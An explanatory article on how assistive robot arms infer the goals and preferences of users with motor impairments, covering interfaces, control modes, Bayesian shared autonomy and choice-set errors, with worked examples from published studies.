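# Inferring what people with motor impairments want from an assistive robot

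## What must an assistive robot infer, and from what signals?

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, usually mounted on a powered wheelchair, that lets a person with little or no use of their own arms pick up a cup, open a door or scratch their head. The person steers it through an interface, such as a joystick, a set of switches around the head or a tube that registers breath, which turns a movement they can still make into a signal. These interfaces send one, two or three signals at a time. The robot has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, because its hand can travel in three directions and turn in three more, and its gripper opens and closes. Software can control some of the remaining movements, but only if it can infer what the person wants from those few signals.

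*Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 17 million people in the United States have a disability that limits independent living. Far fewer own a robotic arm, and in 2016 the JACO, a wheelchair-mounted arm from the Canadian firm Kinova, had a little over 150 users, according to *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa). Chung, Styler and colleagues interviewed eleven owners of such arms for *Robotic Assistance in Action* (2023). One has a spinal cord injury and scored 2 on a questionnaire that rates arm and hand function from 0 to 128. A joystick at the left hand drives both the wheelchair and the arm, and a small switch changes which of the arm's movements the joystick controls. After eight years with a JACO, this owner still found it cumbersome to go back and forth between driving and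 reaching.

What a person can do after a spinal cord injury in the neck depends on the level of the injury, numbered downwards from C1 at the base of the skull. Guest, Datta and colleagues (2022) describe the effects in *Pathophysiology, Classification and Comorbidities after Traumatic Spinal Cord Injury*: people injured at C1 to C3 need total assistance and probably a ventilator, those injured at C4 usually breathe unaided, those injured at C5 can bend the elbow, and those injured at C6 can extend the wrist. *Multimodal decoding and congruent sensory information enhance reaching performance* reports that after an injury at C4 or above, a shrug of the shoulder may be the only arm movement left.

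### The interfaces

A joystick registers tilt forwards, backwards, left and right, and some models also register twist. Its signals are graded, so a slight tilt moves the arm slowly. People work joysticks with the hand, chin or foot. In a clinical survey of wheelchair interfaces that Chung and colleagues cite, 81% of users had an ordinary joystick, 9% a chin control, 6% a sip-and-puff and 4% a head or foot control.

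*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020) uses a head array with three on/off switches in a headrest. The user presses the left or right switch with their head to move the robot's hand one way or the other along a single axis, and presses the back switch to change the axis.

A sip-and-puff is a tube in which a sensor measures air pressure. The pressure varies continuously, but clinical set-ups usually divide it at fixed thresholds into four commands: soft puff, soft sip, hard puff and hard sip. In *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (2026), Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues use the two soft commands to move the robot forwards or backwards along one direction, and the two hard ones to change the direction.

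### Control modes, counted on a cup

A control mode is the subset of the robot's movements that the interface commands at a given moment. The fewer signals an interface can send at once, the more modes the user needs.

| Interface | Signals at once | Control modes for arm and gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Three-axis joystick | 3 | at least 3 |
| Two-axis joystick | 2 | 4 or 5, depending on the set-up |
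| Head array | 1 | 7 |
| Sip-and-puff | 1 | 7 |

In one of Barsoum and colleagues' test tasks, the user picks up a cup, carries it across the table and sets it down upside-down, as when unloading a dish rack. Their sip-and-puff modes run in this order: forward–back, left–right, up–down, three rotations, gripper. Suppose the arm starts in the forward–back mode with the gripper open, and every movement comes out right the first time. The user puffs softly to bring the hand forward, puffs hard once to reach the left–right mode, lines the hand up, puffs hard again and lowers it to the cup. The modes form a ring, so three hard sips reach the gripper, and a soft breath closes it. Three hard puffs lead back to up–down for the lift. One hard sip then lets the user carry the cup across, two hard puffs reach the rotation that turns it over, one hard sip returns to up–down to lower the hand, and three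 more reach the gripper to let go. The task takes nine movements and fifteen mode switches, so well over half of the breaths only change the mode.

Practice falls short of this ideal. In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall asked two people with cervical spinal cord injuries to move a cup from a shelf to a table without turning it over, using a robot arm controlled by sip-and-puff. A woman of 40, who had driven her wheelchair by joystick for twenty years, needed 34 and 49 mode switches in her two unassisted attempts, which took two to three minutes each. A man of 58, who does not use a powered wheelchair, needed 135 and 126. His attempts lasted about eight minutes each, the arm hit things five times in one and six in the other, and the second attempt failed. Two people are too few to give an average, but they produced very different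 signals with the same interface and task.

A better interface reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues gave eleven non-disabled people a three-axis joystick and three kitchen tasks. Under the standard scheme, they averaged 11.1 mode switches and 112 seconds per task. Herlant and colleagues found that six able-bodied users spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, and did not get faster at it over half an hour and more than a hundred switches. The order of the modes also matters, because on the JACO with a two-axis joystick, the two modes people use most are one press apart in one direction and three in the other. Users must also remember which mode they are in, and employees of Kinova, which makes the JACO, told Herlant and colleagues that forgetting it can be "a real nightmare".

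One remedy is to let the robot change modes by itself. Herlant and colleagues computed, for each position of a simulated robot, the mode from which the user could reach the target fastest. *LAMS* (2025) uses a large language model to choose the mode. But the best mode depends on the user's target, so the robot needs an estimate of that target even to help with mode changes.

### Command, goal and preference

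From one and the same puff a robot can try to infer things at three levels.

The most immediate thing to infer is the intended command, the signal the user meant to send. *Interface-Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy* (Argall, 2023) describes the steps from intention to movement. A person wants the robot to act in some way, chooses how to operate the interface, and operates it, and the robot converts the signal the interface registers into movement. This registered signal, called the measured command, can differ from the intended one. For example, a user may mean to puff softly to move the arm but puff hard enough to cross the threshold for changing modes, so the arm changes mode instead. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2021) describes the user's physical limits and the interface as together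 masking the intended signal. Models of that distortion can help to undo it.

The goal is the outcome the user wants now. In Gopinath and Argall's work, it is one of a short list of objects on the table. The goal lasts for one reach and may be different a minute later.

Preferences last longer, and concern how the robot should do a task, such as how upright to keep a full cup. Researchers write them as a reward function, which scores each possible movement of the robot by how much the user values it. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) builds the score from measurable features of a movement, each multiplied by a weight. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations, in which the user steers the arm to teach it a task.

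An error at one of these levels can cause errors at the levels above it. If a user puffs too hard and the next soft breath therefore pushes the hand sideways, software that assumes the measured command is the intended one will count the motion as evidence that the user wants whichever cup is on that side. If the user was giving a demonstration, the software will record the detour as a possible preference.

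### Four reasons for a missing movement

An assistive robot may also infer what a user wants from what the user does not do. If the hand never travels diagonally, or a cup never stays quite level, the robot may conclude that the user does not care for either, but there are at least three other explanations.

A user may be unable to make the movement that would send the signal. A person with a C5 spinal cord injury can bend the elbow but lacks the wrist control that a lower injury leaves, so they may be able to tilt a joystick but not twist it. Spasms and tremor can also prevent a fine, steady correction, even when the interface could transmit it.

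The interface can also prevent a movement, however able the user. A sip-and-puff commands one direction at a time, so nobody can steer a diagonal with it. Barsoum and colleagues' software accounts for this when the robot's hand moves along one axis and then another. If the user has a two-axis joystick, which could have combined the two directions, the software treats the corner as deliberate and keeps it. If the user has a sip-and-puff, the software treats the corner as an artefact of the interface and replaces it with a diagonal. The rule is sensible but fallible, and Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that a sip-and-puff user may also want the corner. A joystick user with a weak hand may also turn a corner only because holding a diagonal is too hard.

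Sometimes the user can make a movement and the interface can transmit it, but it takes too much effort. Herlant and colleagues had people steer a simulated point past obstacles by switching between a vertical mode and a horizontal one. A tunnel offered a shorter route to the target but required more mode switches. Nearly everyone took the tunnel when switching was instant, but when each switch took a second, some began to take the longer route to the same target. The JACO owners they interviewed had a similar problem at home. Eating took so many movements that they often gave up and relied on their caregivers. A log of only their inputs to the robot would contain little evidence that they wanted to feed themselves.

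The remaining possibility is that the user does not want the movement, and only this is a preference about the task. Avoiding effort is also a preference in a sense, but it concerns the work of steering, not what the arm should do. A robot moving by itself has no tremor, breathing tube or tiredness, so limits that came from the user's body, the interface or the effort should no longer shape its motion, but a real dislike of some movement still should. Jonnavittula and Losey illustrate the difficulty with a cup of coffee that tilts in every demonstration. The user may have meant to tilt it or may have been unable to keep it upright, and the tilt alone is not enough to tell which.

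### Shared autonomy, Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann model

Shared autonomy is control of a robot by a person's input and the robot's own planning together. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, describe it as user and system acting at the same time towards the same goals. It needs an arbitration rule, which decides how much each of them controls the motion. A common one, in the form that Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give, is a weighted average:

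$$u_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{user}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

Here $u_{\text{user}}$ is the velocity the user commands, $u_{\text{robot}}$ is the velocity the robot's planner proposes, and $\alpha$ is a number that ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Gopinath and Argall increased $\alpha$ with the robot's confidence in its best guess at the goal, and capped it at 0.7 so that the user always kept some control.

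That confidence comes from the robot's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible goals. Bayes' rule updates them as inputs arrive:

$$P(g \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(\xi \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

$P(g)$ is the prior probability of goal $g$, $\xi$ is the user's inputs so far, and $P(\xi \mid g)$ is how probable those inputs would be if $g$ were the goal. The denominator sums over every goal on the robot's list so that the new probabilities add up to one. The same rule works for preferences, with candidate reward functions in place of goals.

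To use it, the robot needs a figure for $P(\xi \mid g)$, and therefore a model of how people act on what they want. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability:

$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))}$$

The reward $r(\xi)$ scores the option $\xi$ that the user chose, and the sum runs over $\Xi$, the set of all options the user had. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the user chooses options with higher reward. When $\beta = 0$, the user chooses at random.

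Suppose one cup stands to the left of the hand and another to the right, both equally likely to be the goal, and the user can send "left" or "right". A command towards the wanted cup earns a reward of 1, and the other command earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the modelled user sends the command towards the wanted cup 73% of the time, so a single "left" raises the probability of the left cup from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. With $\beta = 3$, a single "left" raises it to 95%. If instead the sip-and-puff is in its up–down mode and the cups stand at the same height, a puff is equally probable under both goals, so it doesn't change the probability of either cup.

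The answer also depends on $\Xi$, which Jonnavittula and Losey call the choice set. If the robot's version of this set includes keeping the cup level, which this user could not have done, the formula treats the tilt as a choice.

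## How does shared autonomy infer a goal from a few inputs?

Shared autonomy infers a goal by applying Bayes' rule repeatedly. The robot starts with a list of goals the user might have and a model of the inputs a person would send for each. After every input, it updates the probability of each goal and chooses a movement that fits the new probabilities. Some systems repeat this 50 times a second. Roboticists developed most of this method in the 2010s, and systems built in 2026 still use it.

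### From three pushes to odds of 8 to 1

The list of goals is usually short, with two to four objects on a table in most experiments. Some newer systems use vision and language models to generate the list. A robot can often grasp the same object in several ways. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) gave a ball 16 possible grasps, and their software treats input towards any of them as evidence that the user wants the ball.

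Suppose the list has two entries, a mug on the left and a bowl on the right, and the robot has no reason to favour either. According to its model of the user, someone who wants the mug pushes the joystick left with probability 0.6, and someone who wants the bowl does so with probability 0.3. Neither number is close to 0 or 1, because both people also have to move the hand forwards and down, and people steer round things and make slips. The user now pushes left three times. Written as odds, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by one ratio for each input:

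$$\frac{P(\text{mug}\mid \text{3 pushes})}{P(\text{bowl}\mid \text{3 pushes})}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.6}{0.3}\times\frac{0.6}{0.3}\times\frac{0.6}{0.3}=8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Only the ratio between an input's probabilities under the two goals affects the odds, so 0.06 and 0.03 would have had the same effect. If a push to the right is twice as probable when the person wants the bowl, it brings the odds back to 4 to 1.

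| Pushes to the left | Odds for the mug | Probability of the mug | Lead over the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33 points |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 60 points |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 78 points |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 88 points |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97% | 94 points |

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each input is new evidence. A user who holds a joystick to the left for one second has made a single decision, but software that reads the joystick 50 times a second will count it as 50 pieces of evidence. Unless its model treats each reading as very weak evidence, the software will give one goal a probability close to 1.

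### Where the probabilities come from

No one sits down and writes 0.6 and 0.3 into a robot. Javdani and colleagues derive such numbers from a cost, using a model called maximum-entropy inverse optimal control. It gives a sequence of positions and inputs $\xi$ a probability that falls exponentially with its cost for the goal:

$$p(\xi\mid g)\propto \exp(-C_g(\xi))$$

This is the Boltzmann model again, with a cost to keep low in place of a reward to keep high. For a single input $u$, sent when the robot's hand is at $x$, it becomes

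$$P(u\mid x,g)=\exp\big(V_g(x)-Q_g(x,u)\big)$$

$Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost of getting to goal $g$ if the user sends $u$ first. $V_g(x)$ is a softened minimum of those costs over all the inputs the user could send, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. An input is less probable the further its cost is above $V_g(x)$. In the example, this difference for "left" is 0.69 larger if the user wants the bowl than if they want the mug. Since $e^{0.69}$ is about 2, "left" is about half as probable from a user who wants the bowl as from one who wants the mug.

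Javdani and colleagues wrote a simple cost function by hand. The cost per moment is constant while the hand is far from the target, and within a set distance it shrinks in proportion to the distance left. They had noticed that people move fast across open space and slow down to line up a grasp. They call the function a baseline, and it leaves out obstacles.

Many earlier systems inferred the goal from the path of the hand, using only its starting and current positions. This causes a problem once the robot starts to help. If the robot has already guessed "mug" and is pulling the hand to the left, the path will look more and more like that of someone who wants the mug, so the robot's own movement will count as evidence for its guess. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probabilities of the user's inputs alone.

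### Helping with one goal or with all of them

Once the robot has estimated how probable each goal is, it has to choose a movement. In the older method, called predict-then-blend, the robot picks the most probable goal and combines movement towards it with the user's command. How much it helps depends on its confidence in that goal. This works well when there are few goals and they are far apart. On a crowded table, the robot may not be confident enough to help the user until its hand has almost reached the goal.

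Javdani and colleagues saw that a robot can often help before it knows the goal. If the mug and the bowl are both in front of the hand, moving forward is right for either. They describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. Here the robot knows where everything is, and only the user's goal is hidden. The best policy has the lowest expected total penalty, with each goal weighted by its probability.

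Nobody can compute that policy exactly for an arm that moves continuously, because it would have to plan for every belief that the user's future inputs might produce. So the robot uses an approximation, known as hindsight optimisation or QMDP:

$$Q(b,u,a)=\sum_{g} b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

Here $b(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$, and $Q_g(x,u,a)$ is the cost of reaching $g$ if the user sends $u$, the robot does $a$, and the robot then acts as well as it could if it knew the goal. This cost is easy to calculate for each goal separately. The robot then averages the costs, weighted by $b(g)$, and moves in the direction that lowers the average fastest. In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further by assuming that the user would give no more input and the robot would finish alone.

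Suppose the mug is 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the bowl is 45 degrees to the right, both some way off. At even odds, the leftward and rightward pulls cancel and the robot moves straight forward. At 8 to 1 in favor of the mug, it heads about 38 degrees to the left, nearly toward the mug. If the hand is directly between the two objects, the pulls cancel entirely at even odds, and the robot adds no movement until the user's input makes one goal more likely.

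The approximation assumes that the robot will learn the goal at the very next moment. It therefore never overestimates the cost, and it gives no value to actions that would help the robot learn the goal. A robot that solved the full problem might first move the hand to a spot where people who want the mug and people who want the bowl would push in clearly different directions, but a robot using hindsight optimisation never moves just to get this information. Javdani and colleagues respond that users send inputs all the time, so the robot gets the information anyway, and that earlier research suggests people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

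The first answer is convincing for a joystick but less so for a sip-and-puff device. Many breaths only change the mode or fit every goal equally well, so the robot gets information about the goal slowly. A robot that never seeks more information may stay unsure of the goal for much of the reach.

### The grasping and feeding studies

The 2015 paper compared the two approaches in a grasping task. The ten participants, nine men and one woman, all had experience in robotics. Each person picked up a canteen, a block and a cup from a table, once each with blending and once each with hindsight optimisation. They steered with two hand-held joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height, so they could control all three directions at once without switching modes.

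Hindsight optimisation was faster than blending (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021), though the paper doesn't give average times. However, the ten participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One had become faster with hindsight optimisation but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Asked whether they would like to use each system, on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave blending 4.9 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), the average was 2.9. Neither of these preference results was statistically significant.

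The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the new method let the robot control most of the movement and gave only small corrections. One of them never gave any input along one axis because the robot was always moving the right way along it already. People who preferred blending often gave inputs that opposed the robot's movement, although they still finished sooner with the robot's help.

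Javdani and colleagues then tested a harder task, in which 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 used a fork held by a Kinova MICO, a research version of the JACO arm, to spear one of three bites of food. This time the joystick had two axes and the arm had three control modes. The user lined the fork up above the bite they wanted, and the robot speared and served it. Everyone made five attempts with each of four methods, in varying order: direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. The analysis covers 22 people because one had not understood the instructions.

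| Measure | Hindsight optimisation against blending | Hindsight optimisation against direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | more | more |
| Time | less | less |
| Mode switches | fewer | fewer |
| Joystick movement | less | less |
| Feeling of control | lower | lower |
| Place in users' ranking | higher | no significant difference |

Eight of the 22 users never changed mode with hindsight optimisation. Blending was no better than direct control in success, time or mode switches. It took 29.4 seconds on average to predict a goal with enough confidence to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. By then the help was of little use, because the hard part, turning the fork to point down, came first. One user said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me". The turn is the same for every bite, so a robot that takes all the goals into account can make it immediately.

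The difference in difficulty probably explains much of the difference in ratings. People who controlled three directions to grasp a cup hardly needed the robot's help, so they noticed its interference. They had more to gain from help when they also had to turn a fork, using two axes and three modes. Even so, direct control did not rank statistically significantly lower than hindsight optimisation, and on average it ranked above blending and full autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest, but one person complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

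The comparison slightly understates what blending can do. The version in these studies measured confidence by the distance from the hand to the nearest target, so it could not help early even if the user's inputs had already made the goal clear. Blending that based its confidence on the belief about the goal could have started sooner, though it still could not have turned the fork before it had some idea of the goal.

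Hindsight optimisation had its own problem in the feeding task. When the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, some users tried to correct the fork by hand, but the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong spot. The method models uncertainty about which bite the user wants but treats each bite's position as known, so the robot didn't use the most useful information these users gave it, which was where the bite actually was.

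Studies with three objects on a table can only try a few arrangements. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used a program to search for arrangements in which hindsight optimisation fails, varying the positions of two bottles and the errors of a simulated user. Some failures were unsurprising, such as a very erratic user ending up at the wrong bottle. But the robot could also fail to reach the right bottle with a nearly perfect user if one bottle stood behind the other. The hand-written cost may be the cause. Being close to an object is enough to raise that object's probability, and a hand on its way to the far bottle has to pass the near one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a person at the controls.

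### Combining several cues

Javdani and colleagues assume that the user has one goal from start to finish. People change their minds, and they give away what they want in more ways than one. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, allow for both:

$$b_t(g)\propto \prod_{i} P(\theta_t^{i}\mid g)\;\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g')\,b_{t-1}(g')$$

The sum on the right takes the previous belief $b_{t-1}$ and moves a little probability from each goal to the others, in case the user has switched. The product then multiplies the result by the probability of every cue $\theta^i$ observed at that moment. A cue can be anything that has a probability under each goal, including where the user is looking. Jain and Argall used two. The first is distance, and a goal becomes exponentially less probable the further it is from the hand. The second is the user's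 command, which the software compares with the command the robot's planner would give for each goal. The smaller the angle between the two, the more probable the goal. A Boltzmann model with an adjustable $\beta$ turns that agreement into a probability, and the software averages the commands over two seconds to smooth out jerks and corrections.

Jain and Argall assume a 10% chance at each step that the user's goal changes. In the example with the mug and the bowl, this lowers the odds of the mug after three pushes from 8 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and further pushes never raise its probability much above 90%. In return, the robot can adjust sooner when the user's goal changes. After ten pushes to the left, plain Bayes' rule gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and a user who now wants the bowl must push right ten times to get back to even odds. With the 10% chance included, two pushes are enough.

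Multiplying the cues assumes that they are independent once the goal is known. Distance and commands are not independent, because a command towards the mug also brings the hand closer to it, so the robot partly counts the same evidence twice. Using distance also brings back the problem that Javdani and colleagues had removed, because once the robot is helping, its assistance accounts for some of the hand's closeness to the mug.

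Jain and Argall still blended the robot's commands with the user's, but they calculated confidence from the belief, as the most probable goal's lead over the runner-up. The robot gives no help when the lead is below 30 percentage points. Above 90 points, its command gets its maximum weight of 70%. By the figures in the table, without the leak, one push to the left would be enough for some help and five would bring the maximum.

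Jain and Argall first tested the method with twelve able-bodied people, who used a three-axis joystick to fetch objects, pour, and put a dish in a rack. In some attempts, the participants changed their goal halfway. The study compared four ways of inferring the goal: current distance only, the whole path of the hand so far, their own method with distance alone, and their own method with both cues. The path-based method worked well when people kept the same goal. When they changed it, this method often gave a high probability to the wrong goal, and the version with both cues gave the true goal significantly higher probability.

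The same twelve people also watched the arm replay 30 recorded movements and had to name the object it was going for, which they found difficult. The version with both cues was right for more of the time than they were, mainly because they said "not sure" more often. That caution has some merit in an assistive robot, since Jain and Argall argue that help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help.

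Assistance made the tasks significantly faster and reduced the number of mode switches, and adding the command as a second cue saved more time. But everyone did the unassisted attempts first, then those with distance alone, then those with both cues, so some of the gain may come from practice.

In *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, Jain (2019) repeated the experiment with 24 people without motor impairments and six with them (four had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy). Half of each group used the joystick and half used a sip-and-puff. This time the software fitted $\beta$ to each person from a training task. A person's own $\beta$ gave significantly better predictions than values fitted to other people, which is good evidence that users differ in how reliably they steer. Assistance again reduced times and mode switches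 with both interfaces, and the six participants with motor impairments were satisfied with it on the whole.

Jain had expected goals to be harder to infer from a sip-and-puff than from a three-axis joystick, but among the motor-impaired participants, they were often harder to infer from the joystick. Jain suggests that tremor and limited movement of the hand and fingers made the joystick signals noisier. In the joystick attempts without a change of goal, adding the user's commands as a cue did not improve on distance alone. Only three people with impairments used each interface, and they were different people with different conditions, so the result could easily come from one or two of them. Still, it suggests that an interface that can send more signals may not make goals easier to infer if the user has trouble controlling it.

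### What newer systems keep

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, keep most of the method. Their robot has a fixed list of goals, updates its belief with Bayes' rule after every action by the user, and assumes a Boltzmann user who weighs progress towards the goal against effort. They drop the older work's average over all goals and return to blending towards the single most probable one. The user's command starts with a weight of 60%, which falls towards 20% as the hand nears the goal, provided that the robot's belief in that goal is above 60%. They also add robot movement that is meant to show the user which goal the robot has inferred.

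Their robot also takes over completely when the user lets go of the controls, so people can let it finish the task once they see that it has inferred their goal. But it responds the same way when someone lets go because of a spasm or to rest.

*Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* (2025) describes a neural network that models how a person operates a sip-and-puff device. It departs further from the standard method because it needs neither a list of goals nor a model of how the user pursues them. It was built to address unintended commands, and it can help with a task the robot has no information about.

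The methods that do infer a goal all assume that the user could have sent any input the interface allows, and sent roughly the best one. In their equations, Javdani and colleagues take a softened minimum over every possible input, and Liu and colleagues divide by a sum over every possible action. The methods also assume that people steer as if the robot were not helping. The grasping study contradicts this, since some users clearly left the work to the robot.

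Fitting $\beta$ to each user, as Jain did, relaxes only part of the main assumption. A low $\beta$ describes someone who often misses the best input, with misses spread across the other inputs according to their cost. It does not describe someone who can never send one particular input, or whose hand always errs in the same direction. Suppose a tight muscle pulls the user's hand to the left, so that "left" comes out with probability 0.6 whether they want the mug or the bowl. Three pushes to the left are then no evidence for either goal, and the odds should still be even. But the robot's model is of a user who could have pushed either way, so the robot puts the odds at 8 to 1 in favor of the mug and heads for it.

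## How can inability be mistaken for preference?

A robot mistakes inability for preference when it compares what a user did with things the user could not have done. In the Boltzmann model, these alternatives appear in the denominator, and including the wrong ones can reverse the robot's conclusion.

### The choice set

Jonnavittula and Losey write the choice set, all the inputs or demonstrations that a particular user could have given, as $\Xi_H$, with H for human. The robot has only an estimate of it, $\Xi_R$, so the denominator of the Boltzmann formula becomes a sum over everything the robot thinks the user could have done:

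$$\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi_R} \exp(\beta\, r(\xi'))$$ Each extra option makes the sum larger and the user's actual choice less probable, but the size of the effect depends on the reward. The option of a level cup adds a lot to the sum for a user who values a level cup, and very little for one who would rather spill. If the robot wrongly includes that option, a tilted cup becomes much less probable for the very people who wanted it level.

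People also can't choose options they don't notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The robot can easily tell that its list of a person's options is wrong if the person does something that isn't on it. It gets no such warning when the list has too many options, because everything the person does is already there.

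### Three pushes forward

Suppose a user wants a mug that stands ahead of the robot's hand and well to the left, while a bowl stands straight ahead. They can push the joystick forward or right, but a tight muscle prevents them from pushing it left. They push forward three times, which at least brings the hand closer to the mug.

A standard model assumes that everyone can push in all three directions, with probabilities such as these:

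| Push | If the user wants the mug | If the user wants the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Forward | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each forward push is twice as likely if the user wants the bowl, so three pushes again turn even odds into 8 to 1, this time in favour of the wrong object. The robot starts to pull towards the bowl, and the user cannot push left to correct it.

Now remove "left" from the choice set. The Boltzmann formula keeps the proportions between the remaining options and rescales them to add up to one:

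$$P(\text{forward}\mid\text{mug})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1}=0.75 \qquad P(\text{forward}\mid\text{bowl})=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.2}=0.75$$

A forward push is now equally probable under both goals, so the odds stay even however many times the user pushes forward. With other starting numbers, the two probabilities might differ slightly, but a forward push would still be weak evidence. If the user could only push forward, the probability of a forward push would be 1 under every goal.

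Even odds keep the robot from committing to the bowl, although it still can't tell that the user wants the mug. It can move forward and partly to the left, which is useful for reaching either object, while it waits for better evidence. For example, a user who wants the mug will probably stop pushing forward once the hand is level with it. A robot that already favours the bowl by 8 to 1 would need that evidence just to return to even odds.

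### Three-quarters of a cup of coffee

The same error can occur when a user teaches the robot. Jonnavittula and Losey imagine an inexperienced user who wants to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright but spills at least 75% of it in every attempt. Suppose a demonstration can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. The user can only give demonstrations that spill 75 or 100%, and gives one that spills 75%.

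The robot considers two rewards. If $s$ is the fraction spilled, "keep it upright" has the reward $-s$ and "spill it" has the reward $+s$. Both are equally probable at the start, and $\beta$ is 5. A robot that assumes the user could have given any of the five demonstrations calculates:

$$P(75\%\mid\text{upright})=\frac{e^{-3.75}}{e^{0}+e^{-1.25}+e^{-2.5}+e^{-3.75}+e^{-5}}=\frac{0.0235}{1.3988}=0.0168$$

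$$P(75\%\mid\text{spill})=\frac{e^{3.75}}{e^{0}+e^{1.25}+e^{2.5}+e^{3.75}+e^{5}}=\frac{42.52}{207.61}=0.2048$$

Since the priors are equal, Bayes' rule gives "keep it upright" a probability of 0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.2048), or 7.6%.

With the true choice set, each denominator has only two terms:

$$P(75\%\mid\text{upright})=\frac{e^{-3.75}}{e^{-3.75}+e^{-5}}=0.777 \qquad P(75\%\mid\text{spill})=\frac{e^{3.75}}{e^{3.75}+e^{5}}=0.223$$

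These add up to 1, so the probability of "keep it upright" is 77.7%. The demonstration, the rewards considered and $\beta$ are the same as before, but the robot now compares 75% with the user's only alternative, spilling everything.

A partly correct choice set gives an answer in between:

| Smallest spill the robot thinks the user can manage | Probability of "keep it upright" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6% |
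| 25% | 22.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 75% (true) | 77.7% |

One option too many is enough to leave the robot undecided.

Hardly anyone wants to spill coffee, so a sensible designer would give that reward a low prior. But the result is almost the same if the second candidate is instead a user who doesn't care, with a reward of 0 for every demonstration. "Keep it upright" then gets a probability of 7.8% with all five options and 60.9% with the true choice set. A robot that infers the user doesn't care has no reason to keep the cup level, even though it could easily do so.

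The error also makes the robot treat users unequally. If someone with better control spilled 25% on their best attempt, the robot with all five options would assign "keep it upright" a probability of 92.4%. Both people want the same thing and do their best, but the robot draws opposite conclusions about them.

### Random error and systematic limits

An obvious repair is to lower $\beta$, so that the robot expects more mistakes. With all five options, the denominator for "spill it" is $e^{\beta}$ times the one for "keep it upright", and the calculation reduces to

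$$P(\text{upright}\mid 75\%)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta/2}}$$

This is 37.8% at $\beta=1$ and 48.8% at $\beta=0.1$. The probability never reaches 50%, because $e^{\beta/2}$ is greater than 1 for every positive $\beta$. Expecting more noise makes the robot less sure of the wrong answer, but cannot make the right answer more probable than the wrong one. The same happens with the joystick. If $\beta$ is half as large, a forward push favours the bowl by about 1.4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, so the robot still passes 8 to 1, but only after seven pushes.

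A low $\beta$ allows for random errors, such as those of a shaky hand, which partly cancel out over many attempts. A systematic limit pushes every attempt in the same direction. If the user repeats their best demonstration to make the point clearer, a robot with the wrong choice set counts each repetition as fresh evidence for the wrong reward:

| Demonstrations spilling 75% | All five options, β = 5 | All five options, β = 1 | True choice set, β = 5 |
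|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 37.8% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 26.9% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 18.2% | 97.7% |
| 10 | below 0.01% | 0.7% | above 99.9% |

(The percentages are the probability of "keep it upright".)

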